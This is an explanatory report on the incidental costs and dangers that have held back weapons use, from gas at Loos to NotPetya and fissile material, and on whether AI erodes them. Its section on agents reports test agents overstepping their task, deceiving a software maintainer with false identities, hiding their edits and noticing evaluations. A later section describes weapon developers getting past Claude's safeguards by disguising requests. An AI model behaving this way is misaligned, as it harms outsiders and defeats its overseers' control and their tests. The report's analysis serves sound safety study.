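# Implicit frictions that restrained dangerous technologies, and whether AI removes them

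## What an implicit friction is

An implicit friction is a cost, difficulty or danger that limits harmful use of a technology, though nobody created it for that purpose. Such frictions are part of the reason many dangerous technologies have been used less than they could have been. For example, a weapon may be hard to build or aim, or may endanger the people who handle it. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes some kinds of skilled work much cheaper, which raises the question of how many of these frictions depended on skilled work being scarce.

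Radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, are a clear example. They were the first military use of atomic energy that anyone proposed, in May 1941, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which reviewed the records for the US government in the 1990s. The US Army's Chemical Corps ran sixty-five field tests in the Utah desert between 1949 and 1952. The Soviet Union worked on such weapons for about ten years from 1947, Britain studied them, and Iraq tested three prototypes in the 1980s. Yet *Death Dust*, a history of five national programmes by Potter, Bidgood and colleagues, found no evidence that any country ever deployed one.

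Kaplan's interview with three of the book's authors, also titled *Death Dust*, gives three reasons. The weapons were hard to produce and maintain, they looked less and less useful next to chemical and nuclear weapons, and neither superpower saw the other's programme as much of a threat. ACHRE wrote that the causes of the American decision to stop testing in 1953 are not entirely clear, but two stood out. The next phase needed expensive new plants just as the military budget shrank at the end of the Korean War. By then, only the Chemical Corps still had a strong interest, which left the programme open to doubts about what it offered that other weapons did not.

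Bureaucratic politics also played a part, so the friction was not the only cause. The Soviet programme faded once its senior advocates were gone. The friction did not make either country less dangerous overall, since the American programme lost the competition for funding to chemical and nuclear weapons, which were more practical.

A chemical weapon poisons people with a toxic substance, a biological weapon spreads disease-causing organisms or toxins made by living things, and a nuclear weapon explodes by releasing energy from atomic nuclei. In 1948 the United Nations listed all three, along with radiological weapons, as weapons of mass destruction. Much of the science behind them is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses.

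### Friction, safeguard, taboo and deterrence

A deliberate safeguard is a rule, check or device that someone introduced to prevent harmful use, such as a lock or an arms treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union tried to create one for radiological weapons by drafting a convention to ban them, some thirty years after the UN drew up its list, but could not get it adopted. By then both countries had long since dropped their programmes for other reasons.

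A moral taboo restrains people because they think an act is wrong, and deterrence restrains them because they fear retaliation. Neither explains the American case especially well. Some supporters of radiological warfare in the 1940s presented it as the more humane choice because it could make land temporarily uninhabitable without killing anyone. US intelligence also knew so little about the Soviet programme that fear of retaliation in kind can hardly have driven the decision to stop.

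A rough way to separate friction from these other causes is to ask what would still hinder an actor who had no scruples, feared no retaliation and was bound by no law. In practice the causes are hard to separate, because one property of a weapon can contribute to several of them. A weapon that nobody can aim is a poor military tool, and it also kills bystanders. In the survey behind the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, civilian harm reduced respondents' support for a military strike more than any other factor, and many would accept a lower chance of success in exchange for fewer casualties. So a government that shelves an indiscriminate weapon may be responding to its poor military value, to public opinion, or to both, and historians cannot always tell which.

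### What frictions act on, and whom they stop

Some frictions make people less willing to use a weapon. The clearest is blowback, harm that returns to the user or the user's own side. A commander who expects it may leave a working weapon in storage. Other frictions make a weapon harder to make. They include the need for tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to write down and that people gain by practice or from one another), the need for many helpers, and logistical bulk (the mass of material, equipment and buildings that a weapon needs to have its effect). Still others make a weapon less valuable. Uncontrollability, the user's inability to aim, predict or stop a weapon's effects, can make it not worth having even for someone who could easily build it.

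The radiological programmes faced all of these frictions at once. Production was difficult, the military purpose was doubtful, and in the Soviet case health and safety worries also contributed, though Potter and colleagues give them less weight. The kinds of friction should be kept separate because a change that removes one need not affect another. Better instructions, for example, may help someone build a weapon, but they do not give a military a reason to want it.

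The same friction can also restrain some actors more than others. A state can pay for factories and order thousands of people to work in them. An organised group, such as a terrorist network or a criminal gang, has some money and members but has to recruit anyone else it needs. A lone individual has no staff and usually little money. The need for a large factory may therefore stop an individual completely but only add to a state's expenses.

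A friction can also restrain states more than individuals or groups. Blowback restrains a state, which has troops, territory and a population to lose, but may do little to restrain an individual who does not expect to survive the attack. With radiological weapons, an army wants them for a military task, such as denying ground to an enemy, which sets demanding technical requirements. A terrorist group that wants to cause panic has lower requirements. Potter and colleagues conclude that the reasons for state restraint may have little bearing on anyone else. No terrorist has carried out a successful radiological attack either, which they treat as a puzzle. Something has presumably restrained terrorist groups too, but it is unlikely to be doubt about the weapons' military usefulness.

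The friction that matters for any given actor is the binding restraint, which is the one that stops that actor. Easing any other friction changes nothing. Someone who lacks both the skill and the material to build a weapon still can't build it after acquiring only the skill. Frictions can therefore weaken for years without visible effect, until the last one gives way.

### Where the idea comes from

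The most developed account of such restraints comes from privacy law. In *Structural Rights in Privacy*, Surden (2007) argued that society had silently relied on the difficulty of finding things out. Surden builds on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who held that laws, markets, social norms, and the physical and technical state of the world all regulate behaviour by making it harder or less appealing. Surden calls the last of these structure. Structural constraints are explicit if someone designed them, as with a fence, and latent if they are by-products of the technology of the day. This report calls latent constraints implicit frictions.

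Surden's main example is court records. A single case can produce hundreds or thousands of documents, and some contain bank details or social security numbers. When the files existed only on paper, anyone looking for this information had to visit the records office, request the files from a clerk and read through them. This was too laborious to do routinely, which protected people's privacy and gave lawmakers little reason to forbid it. When courts put searchable documents on public websites, that protection disappeared, even though the law had not changed. Surden compares this to the repeal of a privacy statute, except that nobody had debated or voted on the change.

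According to Surden, nobody saw the problem coming because policymakers have no reason to ask what is restraining unwanted behaviour while it remains restrained. The absence of a law therefore does not show that anyone decided a law was unnecessary.

Surden also explains why a replacement law may be weaker than the friction it replaces. A law works through the penalty a person expects, which economists calculate as the chance of detection, times the chance of conviction, times the size of the penalty. Anyone who stands to gain more than that has a reason to break the law. A structural constraint needs no police, because it prevents the act. It also tends to work like a switch, with the behaviour almost absent while it is difficult and unhindered once the difficulty is gone. This is only partly true of weapons, because a rich enough state can buy its way past most difficulties, so the constraint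 stops working at different points for different actors.

Surden ends with three questions to ask about any new technology: what friction does it reduce, what unwanted behaviour did that friction hold back, and what else could restrain that behaviour without restricting the technology's other uses?

Ohm and Frankle take up the last question in *Desirable Inefficiency* (2018). They collected examples of digital systems that designers had deliberately made slower or more laborious. The stock exchange IEX sends every order through thirty-eight miles of coiled cable, which delays it by 350 microseconds and removes the fastest traders' advantage. The iPhone of the time imposed no wait for the first four wrong passcodes, one minute after the fifth and an hour after the ninth. These waits barely trouble a forgetful owner but make guessing impractical for a thief. Ohm and Frankle propose that when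 a technology makes it easier to violate privacy, regulators can require an artificial friction to replace the one that was lost. They add that designers can adjust this friction, which was never possible with paper files.

Ohm and Frankle's examples are all safeguards, not frictions. They work like frictions, but somebody chose them and, as Ohm and Frankle stress, has to defend them against people looking for a way around. This is part of the reason IEX used a physical cable, which a trader cannot bypass as one might bypass a line of code.

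Recent writers have applied this idea to AI, and readers need a few terms to follow them. A model is a trained AI system, now usually a large language model, which answers questions and writes text and code. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Uplift is how much better a person performs a task with AI than with other available resources, such as the internet. A model that repeats what a search engine would have found therefore gives no uplift, however alarming its answer looks.

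Zvi Mowshowitz's *Levels of Friction*, an essay on how inconvenience shapes behaviour, ranks activities on a seven-step scale from automatic to physically impossible. The scale mixes legal and practical barriers because Mowshowitz cares much more about how hard a thing is to do than about why it is hard. He considers most friction wasteful, but calls some of it "load bearing" because institutions depend on it without noticing. For example, applying for a job used to be tedious enough that employers could read the applications they received. Mowshowitz argues that now that AI writes them, software firms receive so many through public portals that applying there is pointless, and applicants need a new, more demanding way to show that they are serious. Lawsuits could go the same way if filing one becomes nearly free. The essay offers examples and no measurements, but its general prediction,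 that people will have to deliberately replace lost frictions that were useful, is specific enough to check.

Limits of money and technology used to restrict what a government could do to its own citizens. In *Friction Is a Feature, an Interview with Bruce Schneier* (2026), a companion text to a conversation with the security technologist, Gao argues that AI weakens both limits. One of Gao's examples of a replacement safeguard is OpenAI's contract with the US Department of War, which forbids using the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance. That clause, which the parties can amend, replaces a limit that labour and expense used to impose.

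### Two hard cases

The definition depends on purpose, and purposes can change. Governments did not make the material at the heart of a nuclear weapon hard to produce, but they later restricted trade in it to keep it hard to get. This difficulty is best split into two parts. The part that would remain if every government dropped its restrictions is an implicit friction, and the rest is a safeguard. Copyright is an extreme case. Copying a book or photograph was slow and expensive until photocopiers, computers and the internet made it cheap. Publishers then added technical locks to digital works, which Surden interprets as an attempt to restore the lost cost. Without the locks copying would be easy, so the difficulty they add is entirely a safeguard.

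A court that could put its files online but keeps them on paper to protect the people named in them is a harder case. Searching the files takes as long as ever, but the friction now remains only because the court chose to keep it, so by the same test it has become a safeguard. The distinction matters in practice because somebody now knows what the friction is for and may notice if it stops working.

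The other difficulty is that frictions hinder good uses as well as harmful ones. Language barriers presumably slow down foreign swindlers, but they also shut citizens out of public debate and government services. Gao counts them among the frictions worth losing, and points to the European Union, which has 24 official languages and pays for machine translation. This view fits the definition, since an implicit friction limits some harmful use but may not be worth keeping.

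Surden draws a rule of "least constraint" from this. Once a technology has removed a crude barrier, society should prohibit only the conduct it knows to be undesirable and allow the rest. The rule is attractive for privacy, where lawmakers can often see a harm appear and then forbid it. It is harder to accept for a weapon whose first use could kill a great many people, because society might not know what to prohibit until the disaster happens. More precise barriers help only up to a point, since Ohm and Frankle concede that any added obstacle will hinder some innocent users and fail to stop some guilty ones. Mowshowitz would allow a blunter approach, in which it is legitimate to outlaw an activity that cannot be kept merely annoying without becoming easy, even though the ban also stops some harmless uses.

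## Blowback and uncontrollable effects

Blowback is harm to the user's own side, including its civilians and allies as well as its troops. An effect is uncontrollable if the user can't direct it, whoever it harms. The two often occur together, because a weapon that nobody can aim may hit the people who released it, but either can occur without the other.

A weapon can harm the side that uses it even when that side controls it. Japanese pilots who flew their aircraft into American ships in 1944 and 1945 could steer until impact, and every hit killed the pilot. NATO's early plans for defending West Germany had the same problem on a larger scale. Planners could choose where each nuclear weapon would explode and roughly estimate the damage, although fallout was harder to predict. But many of the targets were on an ally's soil. After the exercise Carte Blanche in 1955, newspapers reported an estimate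 that 1.7 million Germans would have died.

The cluster bombs that the United States dropped on Laos between 1964 and 1973 had effects it could not control, but it suffered almost no blowback. Millions of the small bombs inside them failed to explode on landing, and these have killed or injured some 20,000 people since the war ended, nearly all of them Laotian. The air crews could not choose these victims, and nobody could switch the bombs off afterwards.

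A remedy for blowback may not make a weapon's effects easier to control, or vice versa. Gas masks protect the army that releases the gas but do not help it aim, and better steering does not save a pilot who has to be inside the weapon.

### Gas at Loos

The British army first used poison gas on 25 September 1915, at Loos in northern France. It released chlorine from cylinders in its own trenches and relied on the wind to carry the cloud to the German lines. Early that morning the air was almost still. Douglas Haig, who commanded the attacking army, had an aide light a cigarette, saw the smoke drift gently towards the enemy, and ordered the gas released.

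In the south the gas reached the German trenches and helped the infantry capture the village of Loos. Further north it hung between the lines or drifted back over the British. One gas officer there refused to open the cylinders, but his superiors ordered him to go ahead.

British medical units counted roughly 2,600 gas casualties among their own troops, of whom fewer than a dozen died. The number of deaths is more reliable than the total. Mild gas poisoning was hard to tell from exhaustion or fright, and some men breathed gas because German shells had burst the British cylinders. Britain lost about 59,000 men killed, wounded or missing over the nearly two-week battle, so its own gas accounted for less than one casualty in twenty.

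Britain kept using gas despite losses on that scale, and the German army kept using it after a worse experience. In April 1916 the Germans made gas attacks over three days near the neighbouring village of Hulluch, and the wind turned during the last one. Incomplete figures suggest about 1,500 German gas casualties over the three days, against 1,260 British, so the Germans may have injured more of their own men than of the enemy's.

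Blowback made one method of gas attack unattractive, but both armies had industrial states behind them with the resources to develop another. The armies came to rely on shells and other projectiles, which released the gas well away from their own trenches, and gave their troops better masks. Gas use grew until the end of the war.

### The Japanese losses of 1942

Japan's biological warfare units, of which Unit 731 is the best known, attacked Chinese towns with pathogens from 1940. In the summer of 1942 they took part in a Japanese army campaign in Zhejiang and Jiangxi provinces to destroy airfields that American bombers might use. The units contaminated places the army was about to leave, so that returning Chinese soldiers and residents would fall ill. Japanese troops then entered some of these places, apparently because nobody had warned them.

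The casualty figures come from a single Japanese prisoner, who told American interrogators later in the war that more than 10,000 Japanese soldiers had fallen ill within a short time, mostly with cholera. He claimed to have seen statistics at a headquarters in Nanjing that listed more than 1,700 deaths, and thought the true number was higher because officers habitually reduced unpleasant figures. No known Japanese record confirms either number. Cholera and dysentery were also common among troops on campaign in China, so some of these men would presumably have fallen ill anyway.

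For decades, it was unclear whether the attacks had even happened. According to *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), an American government report, biological weapons had "never been employed in modern times" as far as anyone knew. The report lists Japan's use of chemical weapons in China, so its drafters had considered that war. American investigators had questioned Japanese scientists about the biological programme in the 1940s but kept the results secret, so the drafters may not have seen them.

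The evidence published since then is much stronger for the attacks than for the Japanese losses. In 2002 a Tokyo court accepted that Japan had used biological weapons in China, although it rejected the victims' claims for compensation. The 1,700 Japanese deaths remain plausible but unconfirmed. Chinese civilians suffered far more, and estimates of their deaths vary widely.

If the prisoner was roughly right, this blowback was much deadlier than the blowback at Loos, yet the Japanese programme continued until 1945. Both cases suggest that a government at war will tolerate considerable harm to its own troops if it wants the weapon enough.

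### The American renunciation of 1969

The United States' renunciation of biological weapons is the best-known case of a state giving up a weapon because it could not control it. President Richard Nixon announced the decision on 25 November 1969, and said the country would dispose of its stocks and limit its research to defence. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) said that germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". He added that it might cause global epidemics and affect the health of future generations.

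The announcement followed a review that Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, had requested that spring. According to *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, the State Department's guide to the declassified papers, Laird also wanted officials to stop speaking of "CBW", or chemical and biological warfare, because the term lumped two separate programmes together. Once officials considered the programmes separately, they reached different conclusions. Nixon renounced only the first use of chemical weapons and kept the arsenal for retaliation.

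The US military's Joint Chiefs of Staff did not oppose ending the biological weapons programme, because they considered the weapons ineffective and of little use next to the nuclear arsenal. The review also undermined the official reason for having them, which was to deter a biological attack by threatening one in return. Infected people fall ill only after a delay, and an attacker cannot predict how many will, because that depends on conditions unknown in advance. Officials concluded that such weapons suited a surprise attack better than retaliation, and the United States could already answer any attack with nuclear weapons.

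Because the effects of biological weapons could not be controlled, the public and foreign governments feared they would cause epidemics, and the officers who would have used them could not rely on them.

Considerations besides fear and unreliability also played a part. Laird hoped to reduce spending and weaken the protests over the Vietnam War, in which American troops were using tear gas and herbicides. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the White House, argued that biological weapons could become a cheap substitute for nuclear ones. A country with a large nuclear arsenal had good reason to discourage that, regardless of how accurately biological weapons could be aimed.

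Nixon's stated reason also does not fit everything he gave up. Most agents in the American arsenal did not spread easily from person to person, so they were unlikely to cause a global epidemic. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins. Toxins cannot multiply or infect anyone, so fear of uncontrollable spread cannot explain that step. A wish to leave no loopholes in the ban can explain it.

The Soviet Union knew the same biology, yet it signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and secretly continued its programme for the rest of the Cold War. The difficulty of controlling these weapons was therefore a weak restraint by itself. It seems to have been decisive in the United States because the government had better weapons, saw political benefits in giving up biological ones, and faced little resistance from its military.

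### NotPetya

Some malicious software has the same defect as a contagious disease, because it copies itself from one computer to the next without further instructions. On 27 June 2017 attackers used an update to a Ukrainian accounting program to release NotPetya. It looked like ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but paying did not bring the files back. The American and British governments attributed the attack to Russian military intelligence, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged six of its officers over this and other attacks. Russia denies involvement.

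Ukraine suffered most, but many international companies had offices there, and the software spread through their internal networks to other countries. The Danish shipping company Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million, and the American drug maker Merck reported several hundred million. These figures come from the companies' accounts and are reasonably firm. The White House estimated total damage at about $10 billion, but there is no published breakdown, so the estimate is best read as an order of magnitude.

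The software also reached Russia. Rosneft, the state-controlled oil company, reported an attack on its servers that day but said a backup system had kept production going. Evraz, a steel maker with large Russian operations, also reported an attack. No reliable figure for Russian losses is public, but nothing suggests they came close to those in Ukraine or at the large Western companies. NotPetya was therefore highly uncontrollable but, as far as anyone can tell, caused modest blowback.

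Analysts disagree about how much of this was intended. The attackers may have misjudged how far the software would spread. They may also have been content for foreign companies to learn that doing business in Ukraine was risky, in which case the worldwide damage partly benefited them.

Later Russian behaviour somewhat supports the idea of a mistake. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its hackers again used data-destroying software, but they mostly confined it to particular networks inside the country, according to Microsoft, which was helping to defend Ukrainian networks. Fear of drawing NATO into the war could explain this just as well as a lesson learned in 2017. Either way, the attackers kept using this kind of weapon but took more care over where it went, much as armies had done with gas in 1916.

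### Whom these frictions restrain

Blowback puts a state's troops, territory and population at risk, and it can also harm relations with allies whose cooperation the state needs. According to the State Department, officials in the American review of 1969 had instructions to study how the programmes affected relations with allies, and they debated whether to tell the West German government about chemical weapons that the United States kept in West Germany.

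Governments worry less about blowback if they are indifferent to their soldiers' lives or if their target is far away. Secrecy can also weaken this restraint, as it may have in Zhejiang, because commanders cannot account for a danger they have not been told about.

Armed groups with a political cause are in a similar position to states because they depend on supporters. In November 1987 the Provisional IRA, which was fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland, killed eleven people with a bomb at a remembrance ceremony in Enniskillen. It expressed regret, and the attack reduced its support even among Irish nationalists. Criminals have their own reasons for caution. After an attack by the ransomware group DarkSide interrupted fuel supplies on the American east coast in 2021, the group said it wanted money and did not want to cause problems for society. It promised to check its partners'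 targets in future and soon shut down under pressure from the authorities.

These restraints largely disappear for people who accept or want indiscriminate harm. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, for example, was not deterred by the danger to its own members. Someone who hopes for a global catastrophe has no allies to protect, and may see it as an advantage that nobody can stop a weapon once it is released.

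Unpredictability can still be a problem for such a person, because a weapon with unpredictable effects may have no effect at all. A determined attacker therefore has a practical reason to prefer something more dependable, such as a gun or a conventional bomb. This restraint is much weaker than the one on a state, because it depends only on the chance that the weapon fails, not on who would suffer if it worked.

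### Better control

AI could make weapons easier to control by improving prediction and guidance. Haig's decision to release gas at Loos depended on a guess about the wind over the next hour. People who can reliably forecast where a weapon's effects will go have less reason to avoid using it, unless the forecast shows that it will hit the wrong people. With a reliable forecast, a cautious commander at Loos would probably have cancelled the release on the northern part of the front and gone ahead in the south.

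Guidance has a more one-sided effect, because it changes where the weapon goes as well as what the user knows. Several armies have tested software that helps a drone find its target. This software makes a small weapon useful for tasks that once needed a much larger one, and it may reduce bystander deaths per strike. Since civilian deaths reduce public support for strikes, a more precise weapon should meet less opposition. Each attack would then probably do less harm, but there would probably be more attacks, so total harm could rise or fall.

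Limiting a cyberattack's damage to its target has so far required a lot of skilled work. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian uranium enrichment equipment, spread beyond its creators' control to roughly 100,000 computers around the world. It did little harm to most of them because its creators, by most accounts the United States and Israel, had written it to interfere only with the equipment they were targeting.

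If AI makes it cheaper to confine a cyberattack to its intended targets, more attackers will be able to afford to do so, and those who worry about causing another NotPetya will have less reason to hold back. Attackers who do not care whom they hurt will probably not bother to limit the damage. No published study seems to have measured either effect, so both are inferred from what is known about the costs.

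Some public reports raise the concern that AI could make biological weapons more selective. The public evidence for this is thin and mostly speculative.

### Agents that exceed their task

AI also creates a new source of uncontrollable effects, because an agent chooses how to pursue its goal. Gas drifts with the wind, and a program like NotPetya repeats the steps its developers wrote, but an agent may find methods that its user neither foresaw nor wanted.

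The clearest public case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it was measuring how well several models could hack into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to see the models' full abilities. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. These occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

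In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created several false identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, the volunteer who reviews changes, to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm, but it said the margin was narrow in several cases.

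No one had told the agent to deceive anybody. It also had not broken out of its test environment, since it had been given internet access. AISI listed several contributing causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it seem impossible to solve by legitimate means. The testers had not forbidden the agents to involve outsiders in their instructions, because they had not thought this necessary. But some agents behaved the same way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

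A few agents did this under unusual conditions, and the models available to the public have their filters on. The test still reasonably approximates an attacker sending an agent against a chosen target, because the institute wanted a skilled hacker and the agent it got also attacked strangers. This was a case of uncontrollable effects with hardly any blowback, since the people at risk were outsiders.

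The institute could stop its agents far more easily than anyone could stop NotPetya, and it ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert. But by then the behaviour had been going on for three days, and one agent had left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind, which switching off an agent does not remove.

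An obvious explanation is that Mythos 5 took the maintainer for part of the simulation, since it described its targets as "personas". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this for AISI by replaying the incident with simulated responses, so that nothing reached the real internet. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added facts to this summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test, then either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation.

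After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But it kept attacking in every sample, even after sixteen additions. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would hurt real people, although for some of them the result depended on how the question was worded.

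Järviniemi and colleagues interpret this as motivated reasoning, in which the model favours whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the view that the target was simulated. Anthropic had identified similar causes, which it called biased reasoning and recklessness, in its own earlier incidents. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect, because it relies heavily on what the models wrote about themselves and AISI had no access to details of their training.

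In a second experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six ranged from 0% to 8%. The result for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs the model wrote that the responses it received were fabricated.

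The models also stopped for different reasons. Some mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5 and two others mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. Some of those obstacles are safeguards against automated programs, and others are ordinary difficulties. Practical difficulty was often what held these three models back, and the researchers expect more attacks wherever it is lower. They also suggest that this may partly explain why some models attacked less often than their more capable successors.

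This kind of uncontrollability will not restrain everyone who might use an agent. AISI, which had every reason to avoid harming strangers, tightened its control of internet access and introduced monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test, but it kept testing. An army might hesitate to release an agent that could attack an ally's hospital on the way to its target, but a criminal gang has less reason to hesitate, and someone who wants disorder has none.

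Caution restrains users only if they can foresee the danger. Anthropic models newer than Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in at most 1% of the simulated challenges, which looks like a large improvement. But those models also recognised far more often that their behaviour was being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether they had become safer or only better at noticing the test. If they had only become better at noticing it, an army or company that relies on such results will overestimate its control over its agents.

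## Bulk, materials and facilities

Many weapons require large amounts of material, which someone has to produce and transport. Some materials are also hard to get even in small amounts. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical, but the German army needed 5,730 cylinders of it to cover about six kilometres of front in its first large gas attack, at Ypres in April 1915. A nuclear bomb needs far less material, but hardly anyone can obtain the uranium or plutonium.

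### Cost and visibility

Bulk costs money and attracts attention. A factory needs land, machinery, electricity and staff, which individuals and most groups cannot afford. It is also visible in satellite photographs, its staff may talk, and its equipment comes from suppliers who keep records. A government that can afford the plant may still worry that inspectors or foreign intelligence services will find it and that sanctions, sabotage or an air strike will follow. Anything that shrinks a weapon's bulk weakens both restraints, because a workshop is cheaper than a factory and harder to find.

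A large project's visibility is a less dependable restraint than its cost. More than 100,000 people worked on the American atomic bomb during the Second World War, yet Germany and Japan never learned how large the project was. The Soviet Union did, but through spies. Before the Gulf War of 1991, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites but missed a large secret programme to enrich uranium. In 2002, an exiled opposition group did reveal Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz before it was finished.

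A weapons programme's size reveals it only if its buildings look different from ordinary industrial ones. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of people through Biopreparat, an organisation that also did civilian work. Western governments grasped the programme's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. A determined state may also continue after its programme is discovered. American satellites had watched North Korea's main nuclear site since the 1980s, but the country still tested a bomb in 2006.

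### Gas as an industrial product

The armies of the First World War used about 124,000 tons of gas, rising from less than 4,000 tons in 1915 to 65,000 in 1918. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online attributes this mass production to the warring countries' scientific and industrial assets. By the end of the war, about 70 British factories were involved. Germany stayed ahead because it had the largest dye industry, which could make the necessary chemicals in quantity. Russia's chemical industry was much weaker, and its army needed more than a year to respond to the first German gas attacks with gas of its own.

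Gas killed nearly 100,000 people in the First World War, according to *Chemical Weapons*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). That is about 1% of the war's nine to eleven million military deaths. The figure is rough because records of gas casualties are inherently inaccurate, according to 1914-1918-online. In the usual breakdown, more than half of the dead were Russian, and the Russian records are especially poor.

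Taken at face value, these totals mean the armies used more than a ton of gas for every person it killed. High explosive probably killed more people per ton, since the armies fired about two million tons of it and artillery was the war's main killer. Bulk was only part of the reason gas killed so few people. Soldiers had masks within weeks of the first attack, and good ones by 1917. Commanders also used much of the gas to exhaust enemy troops and slow their artillery fire, which it could do without killing anyone.

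None of this kept the great powers from using gas, because they already had the factories. Bulk mainly determined who could use gas on a large scale, and how soon. It also restrains terrorists less than the wartime tonnages suggest, because those amounts were used against masked soldiers over miles of open ground. An attack on unprotected civilians would take much less gas.

### Fissile material

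Most of the bulk in a nuclear weapons program is in the plants that produce the bomb's fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium whose atoms can sustain a rapid chain reaction. The plants are needed because natural uranium contains too little of the right kind and plutonium hardly occurs in nature. In 1939 the physicist Niels Bohr argued that nobody could build a bomb without turning the United States into "one huge factory". The US National Park Service, which looks after some of the Manhattan Project sites, considers him essentially right.

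The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak and cost almost $2 billion. More than 90% of the money went on building factories and producing fissile material, and less than 10% on developing and making the weapons. K-25, an enrichment plant in Tennessee, was the largest building in the world when it opened, and more than 25,000 people worked to build it.

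An AI model that answered questions about weapon design would help with the cheaper part of the work but very little with the expensive part, producing fissile material. Fissile material is therefore the clearest example of a binding restraint on an individual or a terrorist group. No such group is known to have produced any. Stealing or buying it would avoid the need for a plant, which is why governments guard and count their stocks.

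However, the difficulty of producing fissile material can change. Later enrichment plants use a different process and are a fraction of the size of K-25, and Iran built one inside a mountain. Engineers achieved this over several decades without AI. If AI speeds up engineering research in general, it could presumably shrink such plants further, but there is no public evidence that it has. Even the smaller plants have so far been state projects.

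### Software

Software is the extreme case among dangerous technologies because it has almost no bulk. The people behind NotPetya, a destructive program released in 2017, caused damage in many countries without a factory, a stockpile or a delivery vehicle. A second copy costs practically nothing, and inspectors have no building to look for, so neither effect of bulk restrains attackers. The remaining restraints are the skill required, access to the target and the fear of being caught.

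A cyberattack may still require some hardware. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, was reportedly tested on centrifuges of the same type, which few people could have obtained. But attackers usually need very little hardware, because their programs spread through the victims' computers.

Training one of the most capable AI models takes enormous data centres, which are expensive and easy to see. In this respect it resembles enriching uranium, which takes a large plant to make a compact product. Unlike uranium, though, a model can be copied. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, the cost of training it no longer restrains anyone else, although running it still takes suitable computers.

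### Missiles and drones

Many weapons need both hardware and software, and AI has so far helped most with the software. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes six cases in which people used the company's Claude models for work on conventional weapons, such as missiles and armed drones, or to gather intelligence and buy goods for weapons programmes. Three of the cases were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

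In the Yemeni case, a cell in the north of the country was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a third missile in several versions. Its members used Claude "in place of human software engineers" to write guidance software. They ran several copies of the model at once, assigning one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all, partly because they hid what the software was for and spread the work over separate sessions.

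The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours its members asked Claude to help find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever fielded a working weapon. The test shows that the cell had a rocket, but not whether its software was good enough, because the cause of the failure is not public. The Houthi movement, which controls much of northern Yemen, has launched missiles at other countries for years, so the necessary hardware was present in the region whether or not the cell belonged to the movement.

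One of the Russian cases involved a small team, probably freelancers, who set out in May 2026 to build a swarm of attack drones that would choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. The team used Claude to write and test the software, tried it in simulation and loaded some of it onto circuit boards. The members said they had received money from Russian state bodies. Anthropic could not confirm this and does not think the team was itself a state entity. Their known equipment consisted of some small computers and boards, and rented computing power for training a model. That is far less than a missile programme needs, though a finished swarm would also have required the drones and their explosives.

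Anthropic notes that the people developing weapons already had expertise in the hardware and access to it. The cases therefore show AI replacing software labour for people who were well past the material obstacles. They do not show anyone who lacked only advice acquiring a weapon. Anthropic also selected them from the most notable cases it found, so they are not evidence of how common such work is.

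AI also changes how outsiders might discover a weapons programme. In the past, governments, UN panels and independent investigators pieced together evidence from recovered hardware and public sources. Anthropic found these cases through the users' accounts, and found the Yemeni one before any working weapon had appeared. However, a company can see such activity only on models it runs itself. The Yemeni cell had already built simulation tools that worked offline without Claude, and a Chinese developer of targeting software was running another model on an internal network.

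### What the drone tests measured

The evidence from real cases does not show how good the software was. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (Anthropic, 2026) tested this under controlled conditions by having Anthropic's models and others write flight software for a simulated small drone.

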